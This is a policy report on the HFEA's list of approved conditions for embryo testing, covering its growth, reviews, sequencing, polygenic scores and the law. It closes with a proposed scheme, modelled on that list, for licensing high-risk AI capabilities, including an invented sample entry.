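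The jury was therefore a sortition panel only in a limited sense. Wellcome Connecting Science's *Evaluation Report UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023) notes that the jurors were not a random sample of the population. They had volunteered, and many had already thought about having children who might inherit a disease. Even a random sample of 21 people would give only a rough estimate of public opinion. If 17 voted yes, true public support could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 95%. The jurors had also spent four days talking to each other, so their votes were not independent.

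The quality of the jurors' discussion is better evidence than the size of the majority. They heard from specialists and produced 15 recommendations. Most supported editing in principle, but only where families had no alternative, and they opposed its use for enhancement. A minority could not support it at all while disabled people faced so much inequality. Jurors also asked whether embryo testing had already started a slide towards wider selection. They raised the main disability rights objection themselves, and people who had lived with genetic disease still disagreed about how much weight to give it.

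The organisers told jurors to assume that editing would one day work perfectly, with no unintended changes to the DNA, so that they could concentrate on the ethics. This was a sensible use of lay people's time, but it removed most of the technical difficulty, so the jury did not show whether citizens can weigh uncertain technical evidence. The HFEA's committee has to weigh such evidence whenever a rare disease has only a handful of known patients.

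The jurors also left others to decide which diseases were serious. They asked for "a clear framework" to identify the conditions for which editing would be acceptable, with tight limits on their number and type. They wanted parents to have balanced evidence about living with a condition.

Involve, the charity that ran the discussions, reported that organisers had confirmed similar projects in the United States, Australia and China. Juries like these can test whether people in different countries draw the same broad limits. To learn whether randomly chosen citizens could do the committee's job, someone would have to give them a file like the one on NR5A1, with its uncertain penetrance, rare but fatal complication and 16 letters from the public, and ask them to decide.

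## Whether approvals are ever withdrawn

Approvals do not expire, so as medicine improves, the list may include diseases that are less serious than when they were approved. A critic might suspect that conditions are added to the list but never removed.

In May 2026 the HFEA's board agreed to withdraw an approval, a broad entry for chromosome rearrangements. It did so because testing technology had changed, not because treatment had improved. It is harder to establish whether the committee removes a named disease once doctors can treat it.

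### How fast the list has grown

The list had 438 conditions in January 2016 and over 1,900 in September 2025. By the end of 2025, according to the HFEA (2026), it had 2,001. That is an increase of 1,563 in just under ten years:

(2,001 − 438) ÷ 9.95 years ≈ 157 conditions a year

The 2016 figure is the least certain of the three, but an error of 50 would change the average by only about five a year.

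The committee added 111 conditions in 2025, about 30% fewer than the annual average, even though it considered more applications than in 2024. The list grew by about 6% that year, compared with 16% to 17% a year over the whole period. The percentage fell more sharply than the number of additions because the list is now much longer.

Group approvals probably explain much of this. To reach 157, successful applications in 2025 would have had to add an average of nearly three conditions each, instead of about two. One large group, like the 32 conditions approved with MRXS33 in 2023, can make up a fifth of an average year's growth, so the total depends heavily on how many related conditions the advisers recommend.

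The number of entries also exaggerates the number of diseases. The HFEA follows the OMIM catalogue as closely as it can, and the catalogue has separate numbers for different genetic forms of a disease. The list has six entries for achromatopsia, a disorder that causes poor sight and little or no colour vision, though most families would consider it one disease. If geneticists found another gene that causes it, the list could gain a seventh entry without anyone changing their view of how serious it is.

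### Why additions outnumber removals

A clinic applies to add a condition because it has, or expects to have, a patient who wants the test. Nobody has a comparable reason to apply to remove one. Clinics would lose a service and couples an option, while anyone who dislikes the test can decline it.

Some people object to particular entries, as the Christian Institute did. But the HFEA invites comments on conditions awaiting approval, so the natural time to object is before the decision. After that, removal depends on the HFEA starting a review itself. It has to find staff and experts for the review, and removing a condition will disappoint the specific families who can no longer test their embryos for it.

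Earlier approvals may also make later ones easier. When the committee considered the NR5A1 conditions in October 2024, its papers included a decision from 2005, according to the HFEA. Treatment can change a great deal in 19 years, so members who compare a new condition with an old one as it was when it was approved may apply a standard that the old condition would no longer meet.

The standard could also drift without anyone intending it. Suppose a committee approved any condition at least 90% as serious as the mildest one already on its list. If five conditions in a row only just passed, the mildest would be 59% as serious as the one it started with:

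0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

The HFEA's committee uses no such formula and must apply the Act's test afresh each time. But an outsider cannot rule out some drift, because the minutes do not explain how members use past decisions. The committee also has few refusals to compare with its approvals, since it approved 96% of PGT-M items in 2025.

The list may have grown because genetics has improved, which Flinter gave as part of the reason for the rise in applications. A disease that nobody could diagnose in 2016 could not have been on the list then, however serious it was. Hundreds of such diseases could be added without lowering the standard.

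This is a good but incomplete reply, and the recent approvals do not contradict it. In December 2025 the committee approved Dent disease, which can destroy the kidneys. In January 2026 it approved a disorder called "bifid nose with or without anorectal and renal anomalies". Whether that approval seems to lower the standard depends on whether someone pictures a child with only a split nose or one with a malformed bowel and a missing kidney. A fairer test would be to ask reviewers to rank conditions approved in 2010 and 2025 by severity, using descriptions with the dates removed.

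However, better genetics explains only why the HFEA approves new conditions, not why it keeps old approvals in place. To justify keeping them, the HFEA needs a working method of review.

Even a careful review would be unlikely to shorten the list. At the 2025 rate, the committee would add 555 conditions in five years, for a total of 2,556. A review then would have to remove 555 conditions, or 22%, just to return the list to its present length, and treatment probably won't improve enough to justify that for so many rare diseases. The length of the list is therefore a poor guide to whether the HFEA takes removal seriously. A better guide would be how many entries the reviewers examined and why they kept the ones that remained.

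### Earlier reviews

The HFEA appears to have committed in 2013 to reviewing the list every five years. It seems to have held a review in 2017, but not to have held the next one when it was due in 2022. In September 2025 Flinter told the HFEA board that reviews take place every five to six years, but if the last was in 2017, eight years had passed by then. The notice to clinics about the current audit did not name any condition that an earlier audit had removed.

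Some time after the 2009 reform, the HFEA planned a much narrower review. It chose seven approved conditions for which treatment had improved significantly:

- Leber's hereditary optic neuropathy, which causes loss of sight
- Marfan syndrome, which weakens connective tissue and can cause the main artery from the heart to tear
- multiple endocrine neoplasia type 1, which causes tumours in hormone-producing glands
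- neurofibromatosis type II, which causes tumours on nerves
- familial partial lipodystrophy type 2, a disorder of body fat
- Prader-Willi syndrome, which causes constant hunger and learning difficulties
- retinoblastoma, an eye cancer of young children

The HFEA said the review would not necessarily lead to removals. Alan Handyside, a pioneer of embryo testing, and his colleagues at the Bridge Centre, a fertility clinic, were not reassured. In BioNews' *Policing preimplantation genetic diagnosis*, they called the choice of conditions apparently arbitrary. The seven conditions did not include cystic fibrosis, although patients were living much longer than before. They also did not include the risk of breast cancer from BRCA1 variants, although a child with such a variant might never become ill.

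The clinicians also asked for evidence of a problem. Couples rarely go through IVF for a trivial reason, and the clinicians doubted that many had done so unnecessarily. This challenge is fair, because an obsolete entry does little harm if no couple uses it, at least while clinics test only for the disease in the family. But whether a condition still meets the Act's test doesn't depend on how sensibly couples behave, and an approval is hard to defend if the medical facts behind it have changed.

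Handyside and his colleagues argued more persuasively that couples who could no longer test their embryos for a condition could still test for it during pregnancy, and might then have the abortion they had hoped to avoid. This is a reason to be slow to remove borderline conditions, but it does not help the HFEA identify them, because the same argument applies to any limit on embryo testing, including the refusal of a new condition.

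The clinicians suggested instead requiring clinics to tell patients about improvements in treatment, preferably through a genetics professional. The HFEA could require this whether or not it removes any conditions from its approved list. A couple whose relative died of a disease 30 years ago may not know how differently doctors would treat it today.

### When treatment makes a condition less serious

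A new treatment usually leaves the gene as it was. A child who inherits the variant still has it, and may still develop the disease. What changes is the chance that the disease will be serious, and the Act's test depends on that chance:

chance of a serious condition = penetrance × share serious without treatment × share for whom treatment fails

Suppose everyone with a variant develops the disease, and 90% of them would become seriously ill without treatment. A new drug that prevents serious illness in four patients out of five would reduce that risk to 18%. The committee could reasonably decide that 18% is still significant. If the drug worked in 99 patients out of 100, the risk would fall to 0.9%, and the case for removal would be much stronger.

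Treatment often replaces one serious outcome with another. Doctors can now cure most children with retinoblastoma, but sometimes only by removing an eye, and children with the inherited form have a higher risk of other cancers later in life. The disease is far less deadly than it was, but many parents would still call it serious. A second commentary, from the Progress Educational Trust, defended testing for Marfan syndrome in a similar way. It pointed out that the syndrome has no cure, though it did not dispute that better treatment could weaken the case for testing.

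The burden of treatment may add to a disease's seriousness. Handyside and his colleagues described a couple who sought testing in 2007 for CFEOM1, a disorder that stiffens the muscles that move the eyes. The parents wanted to spare a child partial blindness, stigma and repeated operations, none of which had corrected the condition. Some press coverage questioned whether the condition was serious enough, but the HFEA approved testing for it. The committee later counted the burden of lifelong treatment for adrenal insufficiency towards that condition's seriousness. A daily tablet with few side effects should count for much less than a series of operations, so reviewers need to know what a treatment is like to live with as well as how well it works.

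The committee's practice of judging a condition by its worst symptoms is a bigger obstacle to removal. Some patients will always be diagnosed late or not respond to a drug, and the worst case among them may be as bad as it was before the drug existed. If the committee also counts what could happen without treatment, as it did for one metabolic disorder, almost no treatment could justify a removal. Handyside and his colleagues made the same argument in BioNews, where they said the worst-case principle should keep even treatable conditions on the list.

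The HFEA seems to ask a different question in its reviews. Flinter told the board that reviewers consider whether current NHS treatment changes how serious the committee judges a condition to be. That question makes sense only if the committee looks at patients who receive the treatment. If reviewers use one standard for old conditions and the committee uses another for new ones, the committee could withdraw approval for one disease and later have to approve a very similar one. Using one standard for both would be better, and a significant risk among patients with access to NHS care seems closer to the Act's wording than the worst possible case.

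Because of the reference to the NHS, the committee does not consider a disease less serious when an effective drug exists but the NHS will not pay for it. This is fair to families, who cannot rely on a treatment they will never receive. But it has the odd result that a funding decision elsewhere in government could affect which embryos a clinic may test.

### The current audit

The HFEA's *Clinic Focus* (2025), a newsletter for clinic staff, announced the current audit in September 2025. The HFEA expected it to take 12 months and planned to involve expert reviewers and "key stakeholders". The reviewers advise, but only the Statutory Approvals Committee can decide whether to retain, amend or remove a condition.

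At its 2025 pace, the committee would need about 35 years to review the list one condition at a time. HFEA staff therefore planned to sort the conditions into sections and send the material to outside reviewers. The committee will presumably look closely only at the conditions that the reviewers pick out. If so, specialists will have even more influence over this review than they have over new applications, because lay members may never see a condition that the specialists pass over.

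Sorting the conditions into sections also lets reviewers compare similar diseases and notice that an old approval is no longer consistent with the others, or that several later approvals relied on it. It would make a rolling review possible too. If the committee spread the 2,001 conditions over five years of monthly meetings, it would review about 33 at each, roughly the number it approved on the day it considered MRXS33. Few would get much individual attention, but the committee would not have to wait years for the next audit when a treatment improved.

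Each approval could also have an expiry date, so that a clinic would have to apply to keep it and would have a reason to produce up-to-date evidence. But this would work badly for very rare diseases. If the only family known to have a disease had finished having children, no clinic would bother to renew the approval. It would then have lapsed by the time another family needed it, even though the disease was as serious as ever.

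The power to amend an entry may prove more useful than the power to remove one. The list already includes one form of achromatopsia with the note "autosomal recessive only", so the committee can approve part of a condition. The entry for cystic fibrosis might one day be amended in this way. Newer drugs have greatly improved most patients' health, but they do not work for every variant of the gene. The committee could in principle keep the variants that do not respond on the list and reconsider the rest, though patients who depend on daily drugs for life may well think their disease is still serious.

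Progress reports have been brief. The HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority meeting on 21 January 2026* (2026) record Flinter saying that several expert reviewers were checking whether the approved conditions still met the legal threshold. According to the March papers, the aim was to find any "significant developments in treatment" that would warrant removing a condition. In May, Flinter told the HFEA board that she expected it to receive the results in the autumn. The chair, Julia Chain, called the work essential.

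The HFEA does not appear to have published a result by early October 2026. The latest board papers found are for 1 July 2026, and include the minutes that record Flinter's forecast in May. The HFEA has promised to tell clinics the outcome and any changes to the list in *Clinic Focus*.

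## What new testing technology does to approved categories

When the committee considers a disease, it asks whether couples at risk of that disease should be able to test for it. Whole-genome sequencing, which reads nearly all of an embryo's DNA, has made it technically possible to test for most of the diseases on the list at once. The committee's review of each disease does not cover whether a couple should be able to test for the whole list together.

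### One test, many results

When Parliament wrote the present rules in 2008, laboratories used one technique to find single-gene diseases and another to find chromosome abnormalities. A clinic received the result it had asked for and little else. In September 2025, HFEA staff told board members that the same technology could now find both, and that sequencing had become much cheaper (HFEA, 2025).

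In a modern test, the laboratory sequences the DNA, software searches the sequence for variants, the laboratory reports some of the results, and the clinic chooses an embryo. A limit on what clinics could test for used to control all these stages at once. But a laboratory that sequences a whole genome to find one variant also holds data on thousands of others, so the limit now has to apply to the analysis, the report or the choice of embryo.

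NHS laboratories report only what the clinic requested, while commercial companies sometimes report more. A clinic that orders a chromosome count, for example, may also learn about a microdeletion. According to the HFEA minutes, the companies could filter their results for UK clinics but choose not to. One board member suggested a list of trusted suppliers.

Staff assessed the extra results that clinics might receive, including these:

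| Extra result | Staff view in September 2025 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Another approved condition | Allowed | It falls under purpose 1(b) |
| A serious condition that is not on the list | Not allowed | The committee has to approve it first |
| A condition that is not serious | Not allowed | The clinic might discard an embryo needlessly |
| Whether a couple's embryos are related to each other | Not allowed | This does not establish whose eggs and sperm made them |
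| Whether an extra chromosome came from the egg or the sperm | Not allowed | No permitted purpose covers it |
| The amount of mitochondrial DNA | Not allowed | It grades embryos and does not identify an abnormality |

Some of the forbidden results could be useful. For instance, knowing whether an extra chromosome came from the egg or the sperm might help a couple decide whether to use a donor. Staff acknowledged that the law could block tests that were good for patients, but the Act doesn't let clinics use them on "best interest" grounds.

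The board decided "by clear majority" that clinics could use additional results if the original test was lawful and those results also served a permitted purpose. It did not decide how many additional results a clinic could seek.

### The "any other" clause

If an embryo is at particular risk of one abnormality, purpose 1(b) allows a clinic to test it for that abnormality "or any other". The HFEA must be satisfied that the other abnormality is also serious, but the couple need not be at particular risk of passing it on. A couple at risk of passing on Huntington disease could therefore have their embryos tested for an approved metabolic disorder that neither family has ever had.

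This clause lets the HFEA decide how far to authorise extra tests. In January 2016 the board used this power generously, allowing clinics to test for more than one approved condition as long as patients chose whether to receive the extra results. According to the HFEA paper for May 2026, members had seen no evidence for being stricter than the law. The list then had 438 conditions, and the methods of the time limited how many a clinic could check. Ten years later, the same decision seemed to cover more than 2,000 conditions.

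Staff gave the board two options in May 2026. Option (a) was to stop clinics obtaining information on other approved conditions under 1(b), which would avoid unnecessary data collection and reduce the risk that clinics would discard healthy embryos. Option (b) was to allow information on some of those conditions, which would give couples a chance to learn about unexpected abnormalities.

The "any other" clause matters only when a couple has no known risk of the second disease. If both partners already know that they carry it, they qualify for the test anyway. The extra tests are therefore for diseases that an embryo is unlikely to have. Suppose one person in 25 carries a recessive disease. If both partners are carriers, each embryo has a 1 in 4 chance of developing it. If neither partner has had a carrier test and the disease does not run in either family, the chance is roughly:

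1/25 × 1/25 × 1/4 = 1/2,500

Small chances add up across 2,000 diseases, but so do errors. Suppose that 1% of embryos unexpectedly have one of the listed diseases, and that for each disease the test gives a false alarm in one embryo in 10,000. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per embryo is:

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Out of 1,000 embryos, about 10 would have a disease and about 180 would be wrongly flagged. Testing for only the 438 conditions approved as of 2016 would have wrongly flagged about 40. These error rates are invented, and a more accurate test would make far fewer mistakes. But a laboratory has only a few cells from each embryo to test, and a couple with three embryos left after the Huntington test would have only two if they lost one by mistake.

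The clause also treats couples unequally. A couple at risk of Huntington disease could screen their embryos for other conditions, while a couple having IVF for infertility could not. In September 2025 staff seemed to accept that a clinic could use a result about an approved disease if it came from a routine chromosome count under 1(a). The May 2026 paper was stricter and said the embryo must first be at particular risk of some approved condition. Option (a) would have removed the inequality, but only by denying the extra information to everyone.

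Staff also warned clinics not to use 1(b) for "population screening", meaning a search for every approved condition. They argued that each extra condition must present a significant risk to "the embryo in question", which depends partly on the patient. This is hard to reconcile with their view that the clause covers conditions for which there is no particular risk. If an extra condition had to be likely in that embryo, the words "any other" would have almost no effect. The HFEA's discretion over licences is a firmer basis for forbidding general screening.

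### What the board decided

According to the HFEA minutes, members thought option (a) was too restrictive and not in patients' interests. They agreed in principle that clinics could obtain information on some other approved conditions and use it to choose embryos. Clinics would have to record their reasons. Members wanted to see the guidance before it went out.

Members were uneasy about which conditions would count. One thought clinics should look for a condition only if a parent was known to carry the faulty gene, which would in practice be close to option (a). Others suggested asking the National Screening Committee, which advises the government on screening programmes.

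The staff paper had suggested two boundaries. A clinic could test for any extra condition if the patient had discussed it with a genetic counsellor and agreed to that test separately, perhaps by ticking a box. Or it could test only for conditions related to the one that had brought the couple to the clinic.

The second boundary is more promising, but "related" could mean several things. If one altered gene can cause several diseases, as NR5A1 can, a clinic that finds it learns about all of them, and it would be artificial to ignore the others. Diseases might also count as related because their symptoms are similar. But a couple at risk of MRXS33, for example, has no raised risk of the 31 conditions that the committee approved alongside it. Although it made sense to approve these similar conditions together, their similarity is a poor reason to test one couple's embryos for all of them.

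Staff aimed to report back in September 2026, but the HFEA does not appear to have published the final guidance by early October. Clinics therefore know that they may use some additional results, but not which ones. Outside the HFEA, Ilic (2026) asked in *Embryo testing* where to draw the line now that technology provides more information about embryos than is clinically useful.

### Consent to 2,000 tests

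HFEA staff argued that nobody could give fully informed consent to a single test covering every approved condition. Someone would have to explain what each condition meant and offer counselling about it. At five minutes each, 2,000 conditions would take about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks.

This argument is convincing if consent requires a separate conversation about every condition. But a counsellor could describe broad groups, such as diseases that kill in infancy and diseases that begin in middle age, and let the couple choose between them. The couple would then need a detailed explanation only of a disease that the test found. It would be odd to insist that patients can never consider diseases in groups, since the committee does so.

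A stronger reason for caution is the Act's ban on preferring an embryo with a known serious abnormality. A couple might have accepted an embryo with a raised risk of cancer in middle age, especially if it looked healthier than the others, but once a test has revealed that risk, they can no longer choose it first. Couples who agree to more tests may therefore lose choices as well as gain information, and they need to understand this before the laboratory starts testing. However, a counsellor could explain the rule once, without going through every disease.

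### Findings that nobody sought

The HFEA distinguishes additional findings, which a clinic looks for, from incidental findings, which it comes across by accident and cannot avoid. Patients will not have had counselling about an incidental finding or given informed consent to it, and its significance may be uncertain.

Under the approach the board agreed in May, a clinic may tell patients about an incidental finding if it meets the requirements of a permitted purpose. For a disease under 1(b), this means it must be on the list and present a significant risk for that embryo. If the disease is not on the list but the person responsible for the clinic thinks it is serious, the clinic should apply to the committee. A couple with frozen embryos could wait for the decision, though the delay matters more to an older patient.

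Staff said that such findings should no longer arise, because laboratories can filter their results. But if a laboratory refuses to filter its reports, a clinic could call almost any finding in them unavoidable. The exception will stay small only if the HFEA expects clinics to choose laboratories that filter or to require filtering in their contracts.

One member pointed out that laboratories cannot avoid collecting the data, and wanted the guidance to tell clinics to avoid unnecessary analysis. It seems right to limit analysis rather than collection, because data can influence the choice of embryo only once someone has analysed it, and a doctor who has read a worrying result will find it difficult to ignore.

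### Chromosomal rearrangements (various)

Most entries on the list name a disease, but "Chromosomal rearrangements (various)" named a whole class of abnormalities. Clinics could test for any of them under 1(b) without asking the committee about each one.

The HFEA's papers give different dates for this approval. The May 2026 paper says it came before the new rules of 2009, while the September 2025 paper says the committee approved it in 2010. The HFEA relaxed its rules on rearrangements in August 2005, which supports the earlier date. The committee may have confirmed the existing policy in 2010.

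The entry was reasonable when laboratories could find only fairly large rearrangements. A typical couple came to a clinic because one partner carried a translocation. An embryo that inherited an unbalanced form of it was likely to miscarry or become a child with serious disabilities. The entry did not require the effects to be serious, but rearrangements large enough to detect were likely to have serious effects.

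Laboratories then learned to detect much smaller changes, including microdeletions, many of which do not cause a serious condition. Clinics began asking the HFEA about microdeletions that were "technically approved" although their effects were minimal or unknown. The Act requires the HFEA to judge an abnormality serious, and it had not done so for these, so testing for them was potentially unlawful even though the list seemed to permit it.

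Suppose laboratories could once detect 100 kinds of rearrangement, of which 95 were serious. Later they can detect 1,000, of which 300 are serious. The share of permitted tests that meet the legal standard has fallen from 95% to 30%, even though neither the entry nor any disease has changed.

In September 2025 the HFEA planned to ask geneticists which rearrangements belonged in the group and which needed separate approval. By May 2026 staff had decided it would be better to remove the entry, and the board agreed. A survey that spring had found that most clinics and companies tested for rearrangements under 1(a), because of the risk to a live birth, so most testing could continue without it.

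The change will still affect some couples, as a few tests will now need an application to the committee and a few others will have to stop because they meet neither purpose. Staff proposed a transitional period in which couples already in treatment might be able to go ahead, but clinics would not offer the tests to new patients.

Better testing machines broaden an entry for "various" rearrangements without anyone having to apply or vote. This happens because the category was mistakenly defined by what a laboratory might find rather than by what would happen to the child. The entry for Huntington disease does not broaden in this way, because the disease is just as serious whichever machine detects it.

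New testing technology is less likely to cause problems for narrow entries, but it still can. As laboratories sequence more people, they may find mild forms of a disease that doctors had thought was always severe, and the same catalogue number may cover both the mild and severe forms. Narrow entries can also be combined in a way that nobody approved. It could be wrong to test one embryo for all 2,000 approved diseases, even if each approval is right for families at risk of that disease.

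The HFEA could have kept a broad entry and limited it to rearrangements that cause serious disability, but clinics would then have decided what was serious. Singapore requires laboratories to read the DNA at low coverage when they look for rearrangements. This rule is cruder and will become outdated, but when it does, laboratories will have to ask permission before they do more.

France has the narrowest rule. According to Vidal's *Diagnostic préimplantatoire et anomalies chromosomiques*, French law lets doctors look only for the abnormality they have already found in the family. As a result, French laboratories make little use of genome-wide sequencing. The rule stops approved categories from growing as technology improves, but couples also miss findings they might have wanted.

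### Polygenic scores

Many common diseases, and traits such as height, depend on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects. A polygenic score adds these effects together:

score = (effect of variant 1 × copies of variant 1) + (effect of variant 2 × copies of variant 2) + …

An embryo has zero, one or two copies of each variant. Researchers estimate each variant's effect by comparing the DNA of large numbers of people, and companies use these estimates to score and rank embryos. NDTV's *Want A Tall, Smart Child?* reports that Nucleus Genomics, an American company, offers to screen for up to 2,000 traits, including IQ, baldness and Alzheimer's disease. It also reports that the benefits in mathematical models were very small, perhaps a few IQ points and one to three centimetres of height.

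There are several reasons to distrust the scores. People with similar genes often live in the same places and have similar incomes, so part of what looks like a genetic effect may come from their surroundings, as Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* explained. Scores also work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original study participants. And one genetic variant can affect several traits, so parents who choose an embryo for educational success might unintentionally raise the child's risk of bipolar disorder.

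Even an accurate score may make little difference to one child. If a disease affects 1% of people, choosing an embryo with a 30% lower risk reduces that risk to 0.7%. About 333 couples would have to choose embryos this way to prevent one case.

The HFEA's chief executive, Peter Thompson, set out the legal objections in BioNews. Testing for a serious condition requires a particular risk, which arises when the patients or their family are known to carry a serious inherited condition. The conditions that companies claim to predict would also fail the significant-risk requirement. The HFEA adds in its papers that a polygenic score does not identify a particular gene, chromosome or mitochondrial abnormality.

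The last objection is probably the most durable. If scores improve, an embryo with an extreme score for a common cancer might one day have a risk as high as an embryo with some of the single-gene variants on the list. The HFEA would then find it harder to deny that the risk was significant. But the score would still be a sum of thousands of mostly ordinary variants, which would be hard to call an abnormality of a gene.

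The same objection would exclude even an accurate and useful score. Parliament defined the permitted tests around particular abnormalities, so a method that predicts disease in another way falls outside the definition.

### Analysis abroad and the critics' reply

Some patients have tried to get round the ban by obtaining their embryos' genetic data from a UK clinic, sending it to a company abroad, usually in the United States, and asking the clinic to transfer the embryo that scored best. BioNews reported that Julia Chain, the HFEA's chair, described this as a challenge at a conference. The European Institute of Bioethics has pointed out that the foreign company only supplies information and does not formally select an embryo.

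Licence condition T88 forbids UK clinics from acting on the results, and Thompson wrote that this applies even if the clinician is only following a patient's preference. The ban is clear in law but hard to enforce, because a couple with two healthy embryos could ask for the second one without saying why.

Withholding the raw data would be more effective. The HFEA holds that data clinics cannot lawfully use to make treatment decisions is not the patient's personal data, so patients have no automatic right to it.

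A reply in BioNews disputed this. Patients generally have a right to see their personal data, including genetic data, and neither the courts nor the Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees data protection, has settled whether an embryo's data counts as the patient's personal data. The reply is right to question the HFEA's reasoning, because whether data is about a person would normally depend on what it describes, not on what a clinic may do with it. The HFEA could argue instead that the data describes the embryo and not the patient, but that is uncertain too, because parents share so much DNA with their embryos.

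The critics also objected to Thompson's claim that polygenic testing is unproven. He had cited the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, which said in January 2026 that clinics should not use polygenic testing yet. The critics answered that UK law does not require proof before a clinic can use a technology. The American society considered egg freezing experimental until 2012, but UK clinics carried out at least 900 cycles between 2010 and 2012. The HFEA's scientific advisers gave PGT-A their worst rating in 2019 and by 2023 rated it green for reducing miscarriage in most patients, and clinics could lawfully offer it throughout.

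These examples show that weak evidence does not make a test illegal, but they do not show that polygenic testing is legal, because the HFEA's legal argument against it does not depend on the evidence. PGT-A was lawful despite poor evidence because it served purpose 1(a), which requires no family history. A score for heart disease does not serve that purpose. If a test's legality does not depend on the evidence for it, even a well-proven test can be unlawful.

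The evidence matters more to whether Parliament should change the law. Critics want clinics to counsel patients about what the scores can predict, as they do with other uncertain information. The HFEA's advisers fear that couples will reject good embryos because of a small or imaginary risk, and so reduce their chance of a healthy baby. Counselling can reduce that danger, but it would have to counter advertising such as the Nucleus slogan "Have your best baby". Tetsuya Ishii, a researcher at Hokkaido University, has argued for precautionary rules while the public learns what genetics can reliably predict.

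Both the HFEA and its critics think Parliament should decide on any wider permission. The HFEA has been asking for other changes to the Act, but the government left them out of its plans for new laws in the May 2026 King's Speech.

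## The case for a list of approved AI capabilities

Several British politicians and writers have suggested that the UK should govern AI the way it governed IVF. Most of them mean the Warnock committee, whose 1984 report led to the HFEA. They rarely mention the list of genetic conditions the HFEA keeps today.

### Who has suggested embryo regulation as a model

Baroness Harding, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, made the comparison twice in January 2026. On 8 January, according to Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026), she praised the Warnock committee for settling what scientists should do with embryos, rather than what they could do. Her example was the 14-day rule, which limits how long researchers may keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory. She said embryos survived outside the body for only a couple of days when the committee proposed the rule, which has lasted 40 years. She said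 the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studies what the models do but not what they should do. She wanted ethicists, philosophers and social scientists to work out a moral framework for AI, and then a legal one.

Lord Leong, who replied for the government, did not take up the idea (Hansard, 2026). On 26 January Harding asked another minister, Baroness Lloyd, for a similar commission on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities (Hansard, 2026). Lloyd made no commitment, answering that the institute already worked with other research bodies on what AI means for society and the economy (Westminster Brief).

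Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, repeated the comparison three days later in a debate on an international moratorium on superintelligence. He thought early rules could give the UK a competitive advantage in AI, as they had in embryo research and fertility care (Hansard, 2026). Lord Tarassenko doubted that anyone could enforce a moratorium and backed Harding's commission instead. He suggested that the commission consult Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others. All four are AI specialists, whereas Warnock's committee included social workers and a theologian as well as scientists.

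In the same debate Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, said that the Lords' AI committee had recommended the Warnock approach eight years earlier but that nobody had followed its advice. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes the committee's 2018 report as more cautious than that. The report recommended a voluntary code under which companies would tell users when AI played a part in significant or sensitive decisions, and it considered existing regulation sufficient. The committee therefore probably did not want a body with the HFEA's powers.

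Outside Parliament, The Spectator's *No sacred cows* columnist called Harding's suggestion the most interesting comment of the week's debate. He wanted Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, to take Warnock's role. Bostrom has written about the dangers of AI for years, but he might well count as a lay person under a definition as narrow as the HFEA's.

Verity Harding, who helped set up DeepMind's policy and ethics teams, makes the fullest version of the comparison in her book *AI Needs You*, which draws lessons from the space race, IVF and the internet. According to a review in the Morning Star, she credits the Warnock committee with producing rules that people could agree on, so that IVF did not become a political weapon in Britain as it did in the United States. A summary of her interview with the BCG Henderson Institute, a business think tank, calls the British system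 a "gold standard".

Verity Harding's conclusion is more about public involvement than institutions. In *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*, a summary of her book, she urges readers to form opinions about AI and express them. She herself is comfortable with AI recommending a television programme but would be much more nervous about an AI doctor or lawyer. A list could record this kind of judgement about uses, but the summary does not propose a list or a regulator to keep one.

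Williams, a canon writing for Exeter Cathedral in *Book Review*, doubted that one country's experience was a good guide for a global industry, and worried about how long the UK took. Thirteen years passed between the first IVF birth in 1978 and the start of the HFEA's work in 1991. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so on the same timetable an AI regulator would open in late 2035.

None of these people suggests copying the approved list. If anyone else has published a proposal to do so, it is not well known. The scheme below is this report's own.

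### How the scheme would work

Parliament would have to decide which capabilities need approval. Under purpose 1(b), a clinic may test only for conditions on the HFEA's list. The same rule would be impractical for AI, because nobody could list all the harmless things people ask a model to do. Parliament could instead name a few controlled fields, such as breaking into computer systems and designing biological agents. Developers could offer a capability in those fields only if it was on the approved list, and ordinary law would cover everything else.

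The statutory test would also have to be reversed. The HFEA approves testing for a condition because it carries a significant risk of serious illness, whereas a significant risk of serious harm would be the reason to refuse an AI capability. The law might allow approval only if a capability substantially benefits a stated group of users or other people, and if that benefit justifies the risk to everyone else that remains with the stated safeguards in place. Whoever applied the test would have to make a moral judgement on that last point, as the HFEA does when it decides whether an illness is "serious" under the 1990 Act.

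A developer would then apply, describing the capability, the people who would use it and the safeguards. The approval would cover any qualified developer, so a company that paid for an application would also be helping its competitors. Clinics already face a mild form of this problem, since most never apply and instead use the entries that a few busy centres obtain. AI companies compete harder and might each wait for another to apply first. The regulator could charge every later user of an entry a share of the original cost.

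An independent evaluator would test the capability and report to the regulator. The AI Security Institute is the obvious candidate in the UK, although Tarassenko pointed out that it tests models only through voluntary agreements with AI companies. The report would cover how well the model performs, how often its safeguards fail and what the evaluator could not find out.

People likely to be harmed by a capability would submit a statement, as Genetic Alliance UK does for patients and families. These people are harder to identify for AI than for genetic conditions. If the capability is finding flaws in software, they include patients of hospitals that run old computer systems, and volunteers who maintain free software and might have to sort through thousands of reports of flaws. An evaluator who measures only successful attacks could easily miss the extra work for volunteers.

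A lay panel would make the decision. It might have 24 citizens, chosen by stratified lottery for two-year terms. Half would leave each year, so some members would always remember earlier cases. Specialists would answer questions but not vote. The panel would publish its reasons, including any minority's reasons, which the HFEA's minutes usually leave out.

Finally, the regulator would publish the entry, and any licensed developer could offer the capability on those terms without seeking separate approval. For each new model, the developer would run the tests listed in the entry and keep the results for inspectors. The developer would need a new decision only if the model failed a test or if it wanted to offer the capability to different users or with different safeguards.

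### A sample entry

This entry is invented, and so are all its figures.

| Part of the entry | Terms |
|---|---|
| Title | Finding flaws in software that the user is authorised to test |
| Capability | The model examines a program, finds security flaws, demonstrates that they are real and suggests repairs |
| Not covered | Testing without the owner's permission, writing programs that spread by themselves, and leaving hidden access behind after a test |
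| Developers | Any developer with a licence for computer security |
| Users | Up to 20,000 named people per developer, who own or maintain the software or have the owner's written permission to test it |
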